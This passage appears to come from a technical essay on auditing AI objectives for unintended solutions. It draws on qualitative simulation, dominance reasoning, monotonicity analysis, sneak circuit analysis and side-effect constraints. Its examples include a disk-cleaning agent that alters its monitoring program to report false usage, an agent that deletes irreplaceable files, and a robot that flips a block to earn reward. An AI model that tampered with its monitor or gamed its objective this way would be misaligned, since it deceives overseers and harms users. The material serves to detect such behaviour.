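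The experiment shows that a program can build such a graph, and that a worst-case formula can greatly overestimate the graph's size when the facts are closely connected. It cannot show how quickly the graph grows as the modeler adds objects. Forbus calls robot planning the worst kind of task for this method, because the changeable facts include every possible location of every movable object. If ten objects can each be in any of five rooms, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 arrangements before the simulator applies any physics, few of which are self-contradictory.

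For such tasks, Forbus suggests building only the parts of the graph that a planner needs. This may be a good way to find plans, but the partial graph does not include every plan, so an auditor cannot use it to prove that something will never happen.

### Why lists grow without an agent

Lists can become unmanageable even when no agent acts. Kuipers (1987) points out in *Abstraction by Time-Scale in Qualitative Simulation* that the number of possible next changes grows exponentially with the number of quantities approaching a limit. If any of n quantities may reach its limit next, alone or together with others, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possibilities, which is 3 for two quantities and 1,023 for ten.

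Complete histories multiply even faster. Ten unrelated tanks that each fill up once can do so in 102,247,563 different orders, counting ties. The order usually doesn't matter. In de Jong's example, an upper tank drains into two lower ones. Either lower tank may settle first, or both may settle at once, and QSIM lists all three cases although the result is the same.

The lecture slides *Scaling Up in Size and Knowledge* attribute the size of QSIM's output to real behaviors rather than spurious ones, so better filters for spurious behaviors would not solve the size problem. Faster computers would not help much either, because qualitative simulation is at least as hard as a class of planning problems with no known method that is fast in every case (Clancy and Kuipers, 1999, *Divide and Conquer*). The practical question is which distinctions the list can omit. Fouché (1991) analyzed many envisionments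 and traced most of the growth to the ordering of events and a phenomenon called chatter.

### Merging regions of chatter

A quantity chatters when the model does not determine whether it is rising, steady or falling. Clancy and Kuipers (1997), in *Static and dynamic abstraction solves the problem of chatter in qualitative simulation*, illustrate this with three tanks, A, B and C, connected in a row. The net flow into B is the flow from A minus the flow to C. When both flows are rising, their difference may rise, hold steady or fall. QSIM lists all three possibilities, and each time the net flow becomes steady, the same three possibilities follow. The list never ends, even though every other quantity in the model has only one possible behavior.

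Clancy and Kuipers replace the region with a single state in which the chattering quantity may be rising, steady or falling. Their first method explores the region with a small, separate envisionment, finds which quantities chatter, and then works out how the system can leave the region. According to *Dynamic Chatter Abstraction* (Clancy, 1997), the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of chattering quantities.

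A second method avoids the exploration by examining the constraints. It has to allow for chatter spreading, because once one quantity can change direction freely, it may stop restricting another. On more than 20 models, both methods identified exactly the quantities that chattered in an ordinary run. These are some of the results:

| Model | Quantities | Chattering quantities | Behaviors without merging | Behaviors with merging |
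|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three connected tanks | 16 | 1 | More than 1,845 | 1 |
| Glucose and insulin | 11 | 2 | More than 2,807 | 41 |
| Cooling plant | 15 | 10 | More than 4,095 | 1 |
| Heart | 42 | 28 | More than 2,784 | 200 |

The runs without merging stopped at a limit of 5,000 states, so the real reduction is larger. For the heart model, the second method took 100 seconds, and the first ran out of resources.

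Merging preserves coverage. Clancy and Kuipers state a theorem that the merged list describes at least as many possibilities for the chattering quantities and exactly the same possibilities for all others. Merging may therefore add false alarms about a chattering quantity. The auditor also loses the sequence of rises and falls within the region, on which the pump controller's reward depends. An auditor could exempt the water level from merging, but the endless branching would then return.

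### Splitting the model

*Qualitative simulation as a temporally-extended constraint satisfaction problem* (Clancy and Kuipers, 1998) deals with the ordering of events by dividing the model into parts. The modeler decides which quantities belong together. The paper's program, DecSIM, gives each part a copy of any outside quantity that directly influences it, so the part for a lower tank includes the outflow of the tank above. QSIM then lists the behaviors of each part separately. DecSIM keeps a behavior only if it can be combined with one behavior from each of the other parts so that they all agree on the shared quantities at every step. Finding one such combination takes much less work than listing all of them.

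For a row of tanks, each draining into the next, DecSIM lists three behaviors per tank, so the total grows in proportion to the number of tanks. In a harder version, a controller sets the inflow to the top tank according to the level in the bottom one. With two tanks, QSIM was faster. With seven, QSIM took 14,474 seconds (about four hours) and DecSIM took 116. With eight, QSIM could not finish and DecSIM took 442 seconds. DecSIM's time more than doubled with each tank after the fifth, so in this case splitting the model delays the rapid growth in running time but does not prevent it.

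Coverage still holds here, because every behavior of the whole model appears in the lists for its parts. When three or more parts influence one another in a ring, DecSIM may keep a partial behavior that does not fit any behavior of the whole. Clancy and Kuipers never found this in their tests, and they have a program that can check for it after a run.

The lists leave out the order of events that occur in different parts of the model. Suppose an objective rewards a plant controller for sounding a horn and for venting hot steam. The designers want the horn to come first so that people can get out of the way. If the horn and the boiler are in separate parts, one list includes the horn and the other the venting, but neither shows which came first. DecSIM keeps links between matching states, so an auditor can recover the order, but only if they think to check it. Someone dividing up a model for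 an audit should probably keep events whose order might matter in the same part.

Kuipers's 1987 method separates fast mechanisms from slow ones. When simulating a slow mechanism, it treats faster ones as instantaneous, and when simulating a fast one, it treats slower ones as constant. This avoids listing many possible orderings of events, but an auditor who looks only at the slow mechanism will miss a pressure that spikes for a second before settling.

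### How far these methods scale

Kuipers wrote in 2001 that merging and splitting had "in principle" eliminated intractable branching, because they remove the two sources of distinctions that modelers do not care about. De Jong was less optimistic, writing in a 2004 review that these remedies help to some extent, but that lists for large systems are still likely to become unmanageably long unless the modeler adds information such as numerical ranges.

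For an audit, de Jong's view seems closer to the truth. An agent's choices add further branching, and an auditor does care about these choices because any of them could lead to an unintended solution. The models in Clancy and Kuipers's published results have at most a fixed controller, so there is little evidence about how well their methods would work with an agent that chooses its actions.

Another way to shorten the list is to consider the question before generating it. In *Goal-Directed Qualitative Reasoning with Partial States*, DeCoste (1994) criticizes ordinary simulators for branching on every choice regardless of the task, and proposes smaller envisionments built for a particular goal. Kuipers describes TeQSIM, an extension of QSIM that accepts temporal logic statements as part of the model and lists only the behaviors that satisfy them.

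An auditor could use TeQSIM to check a yes-or-no objective by having it list only the behaviors that meet the objective. Any unintended solution in the full list would be among them. In 1998, however, DecSIM could not handle the statements TeQSIM uses to restrict its list, so an auditor could not combine them with splitting.

The heart model, with 42 quantities, is the largest in Clancy and Kuipers's table. De Jong's list of applications of QSIM and related programs includes chemical plants, genetic networks and fatigue in steel bridges. Later researchers made this kind of simulation more efficient. For example, Bandelj, Šuc and Bratko (2002) rewrote QSIM in a programming language designed for constraints, which automatically separates loosely related parts of a model and sometimes saves an exponential amount of work.

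Some newer systems no longer guarantee a complete list. Medimegh, Pierron and Boulanger's *Qualitative Simulation of Hybrid Systems with an Application to SysML Models* describes a simulator for designs that combine continuous physics with software-like jumps, as many AI systems do. Users can limit the number and length of behaviors to ensure that a run ends, but a list cut short this way cannot rule out a failure. The paper's example is a bouncing ball, whose only state variable is its height.

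Kunze and Beetz (2015) built a system that lets a robot predict the effects of handling objects. It runs a detailed physics simulation of the robot's plan and translates the results into qualitative terms. The simulation can include much more physical detail than a QSIM model usually has, but the predictions cover only the cases the robot simulates.

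## Finding which listed behaviors the objective ranks highest

An auditor with a list of everything an agent can do still has to find the behaviors that the objective rewards most. A qualitative list usually lacks the numbers for this, so the auditor must determine how much of the ranking follows from signs and orderings alone.

Suppose an agent runs an electric pump that fills a tank. The agent can leave the water below the brim, stop the pump exactly at the brim, or let the tank overflow. The objective gives one point for each liter in the tank at the end and deducts one for each liter spilled. For a tank of any size, stopping at the brim earns the most, because stopping earlier leaves less water in the tank, and overflowing leaves the same amount but adds a penalty.

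If the objective also deducts points for electricity, overflowing still scores lower than stopping at the brim, because it wastes both water and power. But signs no longer determine whether the agent should fill the tank. Each extra liter earns a point and uses some electricity, and a gain plus a loss may be positive, zero or negative. A full tank scores highest if the electricity for each liter deducts half a point, but leaving the pump off scores highest if it deducts two.

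Any objective that penalizes doing too much of something useful has this form. The designers know the size of the penalty because they wrote it, but they may not know how much electricity the pump uses.

Missing durations also make the behaviors hard to rank. A listed process might take seconds or months (Williams, 1990), so an auditor can't tell which behavior scores highest per hour.

### Possibly best and certainly best

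A numerical case is one complete set of functions, constants and starting values that fits the model. In each case, the agent can choose among several courses of action, each of which fits some behavior in the list.

- A behavior is possibly best if, in at least one numerical case, a highest-scoring course of action fits it.
- A behavior is certainly best if this is true in every numerical case.

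For the pump, the two objectives give these results:

| Behavior | Water and spills only | Water, spills and electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Stays below the brim | Never best | Possibly best |
| Stops exactly at the brim | Certainly best | Possibly best |
| Overflows | Never best | Never best |

An objective passes the audit if no unintended behavior is possibly best. It can fail even when the intended behavior is certainly best, because an unintended one may tie with it, as the flipped Lego block does. If an unintended behavior is certainly best, the objective has an unintended solution in every system that fits the model.

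Most audits will probably fall in between, as with the pump and its electricity bill. More information about the system can then determine the ranking. If the auditor learns that each liter pumped lowers the score by 0.1 to 0.3 points, a full tank is best for every pump in that range.

### What spurious entries do to the ranking

Spurious behaviors do less harm here than one might expect. For a given numerical case, let L be the set of listed behaviors and B the set that the agent can really follow. If coverage holds, B is a subset of L, and adding members to a set cannot lower its maximum. So

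highest score in B ≤ highest score in L

Suppose the intended behavior is real and has the highest score in L. No real behavior can score higher, so the intended behavior also has the highest score in B. The auditor doesn't need to find out which of the other entries are spurious to conclude this.

If an unintended behavior has the highest score, say 12 points against 10 for the intended one, it may still be spurious, meaning that it cannot actually occur. The auditor therefore needs a witness, a concrete case in which the behavior does occur, before concluding that the objective is flawed.

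The intended behavior can also be spurious, since designers sometimes want something their system cannot do. If the 10-point behavior is impossible, the highest-scoring possible behavior may be an unintended one that earns 7. The auditor should find a witness for the intended behavior too. This is usually easier, because the designers already know what they are looking for.

Bounds on the scores can be enough to show which behavior ranks highest. For example, if the intended behavior earns at least 10 points and no other listed behavior can earn more than 9, the intended one ranks highest. Overestimating another behavior's score can cause a false alarm, but it can't make a flawed objective pass the check. This reasoning depends on the list covering every possible behavior, and Forbus did not prove such coverage for the transitions that actions add to a graph.

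### Making the intended score a landmark

An auditor can sometimes replace the ranking with a simpler check. The auditor adds the score to the model as a quantity, makes the intended behavior's score a landmark, s*, and checks whether any other behavior ends with a score at or above s*.

For the first pump objective, let W be the water in the tank, FULL its capacity and P the water spilled. The score is W − P. The intended behavior ends with W at FULL, P at zero and the score at s*, so the modeler supplies these as corresponding values. Subtracting the intended score from any other gives

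score − s* = (W − FULL) − P

W can't exceed FULL and P can't be negative, so the score never exceeds s*. It equals s* only if the tank is full and nothing has spilled. The addition filter in Kuipers's QSIM can make this comparison from the signs alone.

The check fails when the objective includes electricity. Let E be its cost in points, and E* the cost of filling the tank exactly to the brim. Then

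score − s* = (W − FULL) − P − (E − E*)

If the agent stops early, W is below FULL, which lowers the score, but E is below E*, which raises it. QSIM has to list the score as possibly below, at or above s*, because naming a landmark does not supply the missing information about the pump.

The landmark must also mean the same thing in every branch. FULL and zero meet this requirement because the modeler defines them before the run. But a landmark that QSIM creates during a run belongs to one branch, and the program cannot compare it with a value in another. If the intended score depends on how long a task takes, the modeler may be unable to define s* in advance.

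### Comparing a behavior with a changed version of itself

Some researchers in qualitative reasoning studied comparisons, though for other purposes. *Comparative Analysis* (Weld, 1987) examines how a known behavior changes when one of the system's parameters changes. One example is how the period of a block on a frictionless spring changes if the block is heavier.

Weld's program finds that a heavier block on a spring has a longer period. At any position, the spring pulls on the heavier and lighter blocks with the same force, so the heavier one accelerates less. It moves more slowly past each position and so takes longer to cover the same distance.

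The blocks have to be compared at the same position, because at a given time the heavier block may be moving faster than the lighter one, which may have stopped at the end of its swing. Weld calls position the "perspective" here, and much of the program's work is finding a perspective from which the comparison is valid.

Weld proved that the program never gives a wrong answer, but it sometimes gives none. This happens when the block is heavier and the spring is also stiffer, because a heavier block lengthens the period and a stiffer spring shortens it. If the spring's force is proportional to its stretch, doubling both the mass and the stiffness leaves the period the same, while doubling the mass and quadrupling the stiffness shortens it by 29%.

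The program also fails to determine how the period changes if someone pulls the block farther back before letting go, though this question does have a definite answer. The period of such a spring stays the same, because the block's extra speed exactly makes up for the extra distance. Weld proved that no perspective can show this.

An auditor could use comparative analysis to eliminate candidates. If a small change in a setting the agent controls is certain to raise the score, the current setting is not the best one. But the method starts from one behavior selected by a person, and the auditor usually can't use it to compare that behavior with a completely different one.

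de Jong (1998), in *Computer-Supported Analysis of Scientific Measurements*, describes a more general program, CEC*, which compares two behaviors even if they come from different models. Its purpose was to explain why two experiments that measure the same property can disagree, such as a tension test and a bending test of a brittle material. CEC* lists every way in which the two behaviors could differ, and it has a coverage guarantee like QSIM's. So if the intended behavior scores higher in every listed comparison, it really does score higher. CEC* can also list spurious comparisons.

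Vatcheva and de Jong (1999) point out in *Semi-Quantitative Comparative Analysis And Its Application* that CEC* is likely to list many possible comparisons for complex systems and does not show how large a difference is. They therefore added numerical ranges. In one example, they compare an object fired upward without air resistance to one fired upward with it. At launch, the first has an acceleration of −9.83 m/s² and the second has an acceleration between −11.0 and −10.3 m/s². The second object's acceleration is lower by 0.47 to 1.17 m/s², so it certainly slows down faster, even though its exact drag is unknown.

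The score ranges of two behaviors can overlap even when one behavior always scores higher. Suppose one behavior earns x points and another earns x + 1, where x is between 4 and 6. The ranges are 4 to 6 and 5 to 7, which overlap, but the second behavior always scores one point more. Vatcheva and de Jong's program can account for such shared values because it calculates ranges for the differences between two systems, and a constant that both systems share has a difference of zero.

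*Exaggeration* (Weld, 1988) describes a bolder method. To find out how a faster flow affects the temperature of hot oil leaving a cooler, the program assumes that the oil flows infinitely fast. The oil then has no time to cool, so it leaves hotter, and the program infers that any increase in flow raises the exit temperature.

Exaggeration gives the correct answer for the oil, but it can give wrong answers when the effect of a change reverses as the change gets larger. Infinite water would kill a houseplant, but a dry plant still benefits from a little more. Exaggeration might suggest extreme behaviors that an auditor should check, but it can't rule out that the objective ranks a moderate behavior highest.

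### Eliminating plans that are never best

Wellman (1988), in *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty*, warns that a planning program limited only by syntax can "assemble strategies that are arbitrarily ridiculous". For example, it might consider operating on a patient only if a test suggests that surgery will not help, which a person would never consider. Wellman's program SUDO-PLANNER eliminates plans that qualitative relations alone show to be inferior, and leaves the real tradeoffs to other methods.

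*Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013; originally a 1980s conference paper) works through a medical example. A patient may have a disease. Treatment makes a cure more likely but can have side effects. A positive test result makes it more likely that the patient has the disease, but the test carries some risk. A doctor can test or not, and can treat always, never, only after a positive result or only after a negative one. This gives 2 × 4 = 8 plans, some of which make no sense, such as waiting for a positive result without doing the test.

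One plan dominates another if, for every outcome, it is less likely to lead to that outcome or a worse one. However common the disease is, testing and then never treating is worse than doing neither, because the only difference is the risk of the test. For the same reason, treating without a test dominates testing and then always treating.

The plan of testing and then treating only after a negative result is harder to eliminate, because no single plan always beats it. If the test misses most sick patients and the treatment has few side effects, this plan is better than treating only after a positive result. Wellman eliminates it by comparing it with a coin flip.

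Suppose 70% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones test negative. A doctor who treats only after a negative result therefore treats 70% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. If the doctor skips the test and treats when a coin with a 70% chance of heads lands heads, they treat 70% of both groups. This is better because it treats fewer healthy patients and avoids the risk of the test. The coin's average result lies between those of always treating and never treating, so one of these two plans must be at least as good as the coin.

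Treating only if the test is negative is therefore never best, although which plan beats it depends on the numbers. An auditor who looked only for a single plan that always beats it would wrongly keep it as possibly best. The three remaining plans are to do nothing, to treat without testing, and to test and treat only if the result is positive.

Wellman ranks the plans by what is good for the patient, whereas an auditor would rank them by the stated objective. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent earned a point for every test and treatment. Both would always raise the score, so testing and treating everyone would certainly rank highest. The auditor could discover this without knowing anything about the disease.

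Deleting a behavior because another scores higher is risky if the list may contain spurious behaviors, which can't actually occur. Suppose a spurious behavior earns 12 points, a possible but unintended one earns 11, and the intended one earns 10. An auditor deletes the 11-point behavior because the 12-point one outscores it, then proves that the 12-point behavior is impossible and deletes that too. The intended behavior now ranks first, so the auditor passes a bad objective. To avoid this, the auditor should delete a behavior only if the one that outscores it is known to be possible.

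Planning researchers still use dominance. *Make Yourself Special* (Tollund and Torralba, 2026) uses it to simplify planning tasks while ensuring that an optimal solution to the simpler task is also optimal for the original. This is enough for a planner, but the program may discard other equally good solutions. An auditor needs to see those, since one of them may be unintended.

### Monotonicity analysis of a hydraulic cylinder

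Engineers developed a related method, monotonicity analysis, in the 1970s. It uses only the direction in which each variable affects the objective and the limits on the design. Williams and Cagan (1994), in *Activity Analysis*, state its two rules:

- If the objective always improves as a variable falls, some limit must stop the variable from falling, and the best design lies exactly on that limit. The same applies to a variable that should rise.
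- If a variable does not appear in the objective, the limits that the best design lies on must stop it in both directions or in neither.

Their example is a hydraulic cylinder, which uses fluid at pressure p to push with force f. It has inside diameter i, wall thickness t and stress s in the wall. The designer wants to minimize i + 2t, which stands for weight, subject to

f = (π/4) · i² · p ≥ F

s = i · p / (2t) ≤ S

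t ≥ T and p ≤ P

where the capital letters are fixed limits. The rules apply to each variable in turn:

- A smaller diameter improves the objective and lowers the stress. Only the force requirement can stop the diameter from shrinking, so the best cylinder produces exactly the force F.
- A thinner wall also improves the objective. Either the minimum thickness or the stress limit must stop it from getting thinner.
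- Pressure does not appear in the objective. The force requirement stops it from falling, so either the pressure limit or the stress limit must stop it from rising.

The best design therefore produces exactly the required force and lies either on the stress limit or on both the thickness and pressure limits. This reasoning narrows a three-dimensional space of designs to a line and a point without using any numbers.

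Williams and Cagan then require the cylinder to produce 1,000 pounds of force, with walls at least 0.05 inches thick, stress of at most 30,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and pressure of at most 1,000 psi. The best design is the single point, with a diameter of about 1.13 inches and a stress of about 11,300 psi. A numerical program took 46.3 seconds to solve the original problem and 8.1 seconds to find the point.

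If the pressure limit were 10,000 psi, the design at the single point would have a stress of about 35,700 psi, which is too high. The best design would then lie on the stress limit, with a wall about 0.059 inches thick. So either of the two remaining options could be best, depending on the pressure limit.

In general, the analysis proves less than this about the options it leaves. Williams and Cagan's program discards a region when the signs show that the limits there could not block every change that would improve the objective. If a best design exists, it must be in one of the remaining regions, but a particular region might not contain it under any choice of numbers.

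This method could help with objectives because it can expose missing conditions. *Design Optimized*, the website for the textbook *Principles of Optimal Design*, calls leaving something out "the easiest and most common mistake" in modeling such problems. If the designer of the cylinder forgets both the minimum thickness and the stress limit, nothing stops the wall from getting thinner, and the first rule reveals the problem immediately.

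But if the designer forgets only the stress limit, applying the rules reveals no problem, because the other limits still bound every variable. With a pressure limit of 10,000 psi, the result is the cylinder with a stress of 35,700 psi, 19% more than its wall should bear. Monotonicity analysis can therefore detect an omission that leaves a variable with no limit, but not one that leaves it with the wrong limit.

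### Sign-based forecasts on Macquarie Island

Ecologists also have to compare plans when they know the direction of an effect but not its size. The Ecological Society of America's *Embracing invasive species* describes what happened on Macquarie Island, in the southwest Pacific. Whalers brought cats to the island in the early 19th century, and the cats devastated its seabirds. Seal hunters introduced rabbits 60 years later. The rabbits became the cats' main prey but still seriously damaged the vegetation.

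Conservation managers later eradicated the cats. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* combines rabbit counts, vegetation surveys and satellite images, and concludes that the eradication quickly led to changes across the whole landscape. Cats reduce the number of rabbits and rabbits reduce the vegetation, so the signs of these effects also imply that removing the cats should lead to more rabbits and less vegetation. Other factors probably mattered too, because rabbit numbers later seemed to fall again even though there were no cats and no new releases of the rabbit disease myxomatosis.

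The seabirds benefited quickly. An objective that counted only seabirds would therefore rank removing the cats above leaving them, whatever happened to the plants. If the objective counted both seabirds and plants, the two effects would have opposite signs, and a model without numbers could not determine which option ranked higher.

The next project aimed to eradicate rabbits, rats and mice together. *Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island* (Raymond, McInnes and colleagues, 2011) used a sign-based model to predict the consequences. It notes that waiting to collect more data is often impractical or inadvisable. ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project*, a summary from an international agreement to conserve albatrosses and petrels, quotes the paper's conclusion that such models can give consistent results "in some cases",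 despite great uncertainty about how the species interact.

The model also showed that two non-native birds, redpolls and starlings, might increase once the other animals were gone, which could affect the vegetation and larger invertebrates. Managers can watch for this possible side effect, but the model does not show how bad it would be or whether it would outweigh the benefits.

In the Australian Antarctic Division's *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight*, Raymond says that the modeling supports the project's expected benefits. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) reports that the managers declared the eradication successful in 2014. Their declaration means that the rabbits, rats and mice are gone, but it doesn't test the model's predictions about the species that remain.

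Later researchers have used probabilities to get more information from such models. Buckley, Han and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information* to study what they call the "unexpected perverse effects" of eradication. A common technique is to draw many random sets of interaction strengths that fit the known signs, then count how often each species increases.

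An auditor could do the same with an objective. As with other numerical runs, the draws can show that an unintended behavior is possibly best, but not that the intended one is certainly best. The percentage of draws in which the intended behavior ranks highest also depends on the ranges the auditor draws from, so it is not the probability that the real system will behave well.

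## Telling intended behaviors from unintended ones

Ranking the listed behaviors shows an auditor which ones the objective rewards most, but not which of those the designers would reject. By design, an envisionment does not label behaviors as good or bad. Vescovi, Iwasaki and colleagues explain in *CFRL* that researchers in qualitative physics tried hard to keep a device's intended function out of its model so that it could not bias the predictions. Engineers who wanted to check designs with these simulators therefore had to describe a device's purpose separately.

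### Checking the route as well as the result

Causal Functional Representation Language (CFRL) is a language from 1993 for describing how a device should work. It came out of the question of when a predicted behavior achieves a function in the way the designer intended. Reaching the right result is not enough. For example, a room may stay at the right temperature only because the weather is mild, not because of its thermostat.

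A function in CFRL consists of a device, the context it operates in, and a goal. The goal contains small graphs called causal process descriptions. Each node is a condition, such as "the relay is open", and each arrow shows which of two conditions should occur first. An arrow can also specify that the first condition must cause the second, and that a particular component must be part of the cause.

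Vescovi and colleagues use a satellite's electrical system as their example. While the sun shines, a solar array powers the satellite and charges a battery. Overcharging would damage the battery, so a controller monitors its voltage and opens a relay to disconnect the array when necessary. The goal is that these four rules always hold:

| Condition | What should follow | Component responsible |
|---|---|---|
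| Sun shining and relay closed | The satellite has power and the battery charges | Solar array |
| No sun, or relay open | The satellite has power and the battery loses charge | Battery |
| Voltage above 33.8 and relay closed | The relay opens | Controller |
| Voltage below 31.0 and relay open | The relay closes | Controller |

Suppose the simulator lists a behavior with three states. In the first, the battery is charging and its voltage is below 33.8. In the second, the voltage has passed 33.8 and the relay is still closed. In the third, the relay is open.

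Since the rules must always hold, the program checks the behavior from each state onward. The overcharging rule first applies in the second state, so the program looks for a later state in which the relay is open, and finds the third. It then traces the cause through the parts of the model that were active. The high voltage triggered the controller, which opened the relay. The controller is part of this chain, so the behavior satisfies the rule. If the behavior had stopped at the second state, the check would have failed even though the controller works, so an auditor needs finished behaviors.

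The paper gives no example of a behavior that achieves the intended result in an unintended way, but one is easy to construct. Suppose the controller has failed. The voltage passes 33.8 and the relay stays closed, but the satellite enters the Earth's shadow and the battery stops charging before it is damaged. An auditor who checks only that the battery survives would accept this behavior. CFRL rejects it because the relay never opens.

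This advantage is smaller when the list of possible behaviors is complete. Some other entry will have the same dead controller but a longer period of sunlight, so the battery will overcharge and checking results alone would catch the fault. The route matters more when an auditor can see only some of the possible behaviors.

CFRL checks one sequence of states at a time. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (1993), in *Qualitative Reasoning about Function*, argue that this is not enough in general, because an imprecise model usually allows several behaviors and the starting state may be only partly known. They instead define functions in terms of total envisionments. They cite David Franke's account of prevention as a model for such definitions. In his account, a part prevents a behavior if the whole system cannot behave that way but could without the part. For example, a relief valve prevents a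 boiler from bursting.

An auditor could use this definition to check whether a safeguard does anything by listing the possible behaviors with and without it. If a boiler burst appears only in the list without the valve, the auditor still needs a witness for the burst before crediting the valve with preventing it.

### Labeling what a system does

*Combining Functional and Structural Reasoning for Safety Analysis of Electrical Designs* (Price, Pugh and colleagues, 1997) describes FLAME, a program that automates failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how every possible failure of each part would affect the whole system. Early versions of FLAME required car engineers to describe a system's states and the transitions between them. The engineers found these descriptions hard to write and hard to link to the circuit, and a badly written one was no use for the next version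 of the design.

The developers replaced the descriptions with functional labels. As Price and Pugh (1996) explain in *Interpreting Simulation with Functional Labels*, a label specifies what a system does but not how. For a car's headlights, the label "main beam" applies whenever the left and right main headlights are both active. A qualitative simulator determines where current flows, treating every resistance as zero, infinite or something in between. Even for a simple headlight circuit, its raw output fills several pages. The labels reduce this to a small diagram of which switches turn on which beam. If an engineer adds another switch, the program can redraw the diagram with the same labels.

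To analyze failures, FLAME first simulates the healthy circuit through a series of switch changes and records which labels apply after each one. It then repeats the series for every possible failure and reports the differences. For example, if the wire from the dipped-beam switch breaks, closing the switch gives the label "no lights" instead of "dipped beam". The simple headlight circuit has 92 possible failures.

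The engineers do not have to specify what should happen after each switch change, because the healthy circuit's behavior is the standard. An auditor of an AI objective usually has no such standard. When the robot arm flipped the Lego block, both the arm and the reward were working as built.

### Circuits that do something they should not

Sneak circuit analysis deals with a problem closer to this one. A sneak circuit is a hidden path that makes a system do something it shouldn't, or stops it from doing something it should, even though every component works correctly. In one aircraft design, operating the emergency switch for the cargo doors could also lower the landing gear.

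The healthy circuit cannot be the standard here, because it contains the flaw. Bell (2004), in *Representation of function*, explains that engineers therefore have to state which inputs should produce each function. Bell uses a torch as an example:

| Switch | Lamp | State of the function |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Not intended |
| On | Off | Failed |
| Off | On | Unexpected |
| On | On | Achieved |

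The two faulty states need separate names because their consequences differ. The user cannot see if the function fails, while the battery runs down if the lamp lights unexpectedly.

Price's *AutoSteve* describes a program, the commercial successor to FLAME, that applies this test to car circuits. An engineer enters the legal combinations of inputs for each function. The program then simulates every combination of switches and reports any function that operates when it shouldn't or doesn't operate when it should. On the classic documented sneak circuits, it found every sneak combination and raised no false alarms. Price considers AutoSteve more accurate than earlier programs, which looked for current flowing in the wrong direction instead of checking what the circuit does.

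Engineers can also look for sneak circuits by examining the shape of the wiring. NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electromechanical Systems* lists clues for each basic pattern. The H-shaped pattern has more than 60 clues and accounts for almost half of critical sneak circuits. Such lists are based on past mistakes, so they may help less with a new kind of system.

The industrial results mostly concern time and money. According to Price, a failure analysis of a complex system can take months by hand and less than a day with AutoSteve. Ford adopted the program internationally. Aberystwyth University's *Automated Design Analysis and Generation of Diagnostics*, a summary of the research's economic impact, gives these figures:

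- Ford estimated in 1999 that AutoSteve was saving it about $20 million a year.
- In 2009, a manufacturer of car wiring used the tools to save 50 cents on each of 5 million units, or $2.5 million in total.
- By 2012, more than 200 vehicle producers and suppliers had the tools.

These are estimates from companies that used or sold the software, and Price worked for the firm that sold it. Its adoption by so many companies is still good evidence that engineers found the reports useful. None of the figures measures how many sneak circuits the program misses in new designs.

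The method probably works well for cars because engineers already know nearly all the important things a car's electrical system can do. Lowering the landing gear is a standard function of an aircraft, so it has a label even if nobody imagines the cargo-door switch triggering it. An AI system, however, may cause harm that nobody has named. Bell suggests saving work by limiting functional descriptions to intended behavior, but admits that this makes unintended side effects harder to handle. For example, if an auditor has no label for radio interference, a circuit that produces it will look normal.

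Labels can also hide a wrong connection. Bell, Snooke and Price, in *Functional decomposition for interpretation of model based simulation*, describe a room with a wall lamp and a ceiling lamp, each with its own switch. If the engineer specifies only that turning on either switch should light at least one lamp, the program will not detect that the wall lamp's switch lights the ceiling lamp. They solve this by pairing each switch with its lamp in the specification, which adds a little information about the route without describing the wiring.

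### Stating what must not be disturbed

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, take a different approach and specify what an agent must leave alone. In two of their examples, an agent achieves its goal but causes harmful side effects. A robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent that has to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup.

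Weld and Etzioni define two kinds of constraint. Let W₀ be the initial state of the world, and W₁, …, Wₙ the states after each of the agent's n actions.

- dont-disturb(C): if C is true in W₀, it must be true in every later state.
- restore(C): if C is true in W₀, it must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false.

If C applies to many objects, such as files, the agent must satisfy the constraint for each of them. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over a restore constraint. An agent will therefore refuse an order that it can obey only by destroying protected files. But it will leave a file uncompressed if the order requires that, even if a restore constraint covers compression.

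A user can protect files by writing a dont-disturb constraint stating that each file is either on a backup tape or still on the disk. If the planner considers deleting a paper that has no backup, it checks the deletion's effects against the constraint and finds a conflict. It can then copy the paper to tape first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free up space. When an action's harmful effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can also keep the action and make sure that the condition is false.

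An auditor could apply these constraints to every behavior in an envisionment, using a temporal-logic checker or a simpler program. If no listed behavior breaks a dont-disturb constraint, coverage guarantees that no real behavior does. Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a plan that achieves the goal and then tries to clean up, so it may choose a plan that makes a permanent mess when another plan would have made none. An auditor with the complete list avoids this weakness because both plans' behaviors are on it.

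The constraints protect only what was true at the start, so the backup constraint does not cover a file created later. They also cannot express how much of a resource an agent may use. Weld and Etzioni point out that making an omelet requires breaking some eggs, but leave open how many. Their definitions assume that the agent knows the complete initial state, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. A list of behaviors can include unpredictable effects and changes from other causes, but then an auditor has to decide which changes to blame on the agent.

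Weld and Etzioni's agent accepts any plan that achieves the goal and satisfies the constraints. An agent that maximizes a score is more likely to find a harmful shortcut that nobody has forbidden.

### A welcome surprise and a familiar harm

We can use the disk agent to compare the three approaches. Suppose its objective depends on the disk use that a monitoring program reports. The designers expect the agent to delete files, so they describe the route as deletion causing disk use to fall. They add the constraint about backups and a label, "space available", which applies when actual disk use is below 90%.

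| What the agent does | Expected route | "Space available" label | Backup constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compresses large log files | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Deletes the only copy of a thesis | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Changes the monitor so that it reports 80% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Deletes backed-up files that a running program needs | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Compressing the log files is a new solution that the designers would welcome, but the route check rejects it because the agent deleted nothing. By the same standard, the check would have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37. The designers could loosen the description to let any action by the agent cause the fall in disk use, but the description would then rule out very little.

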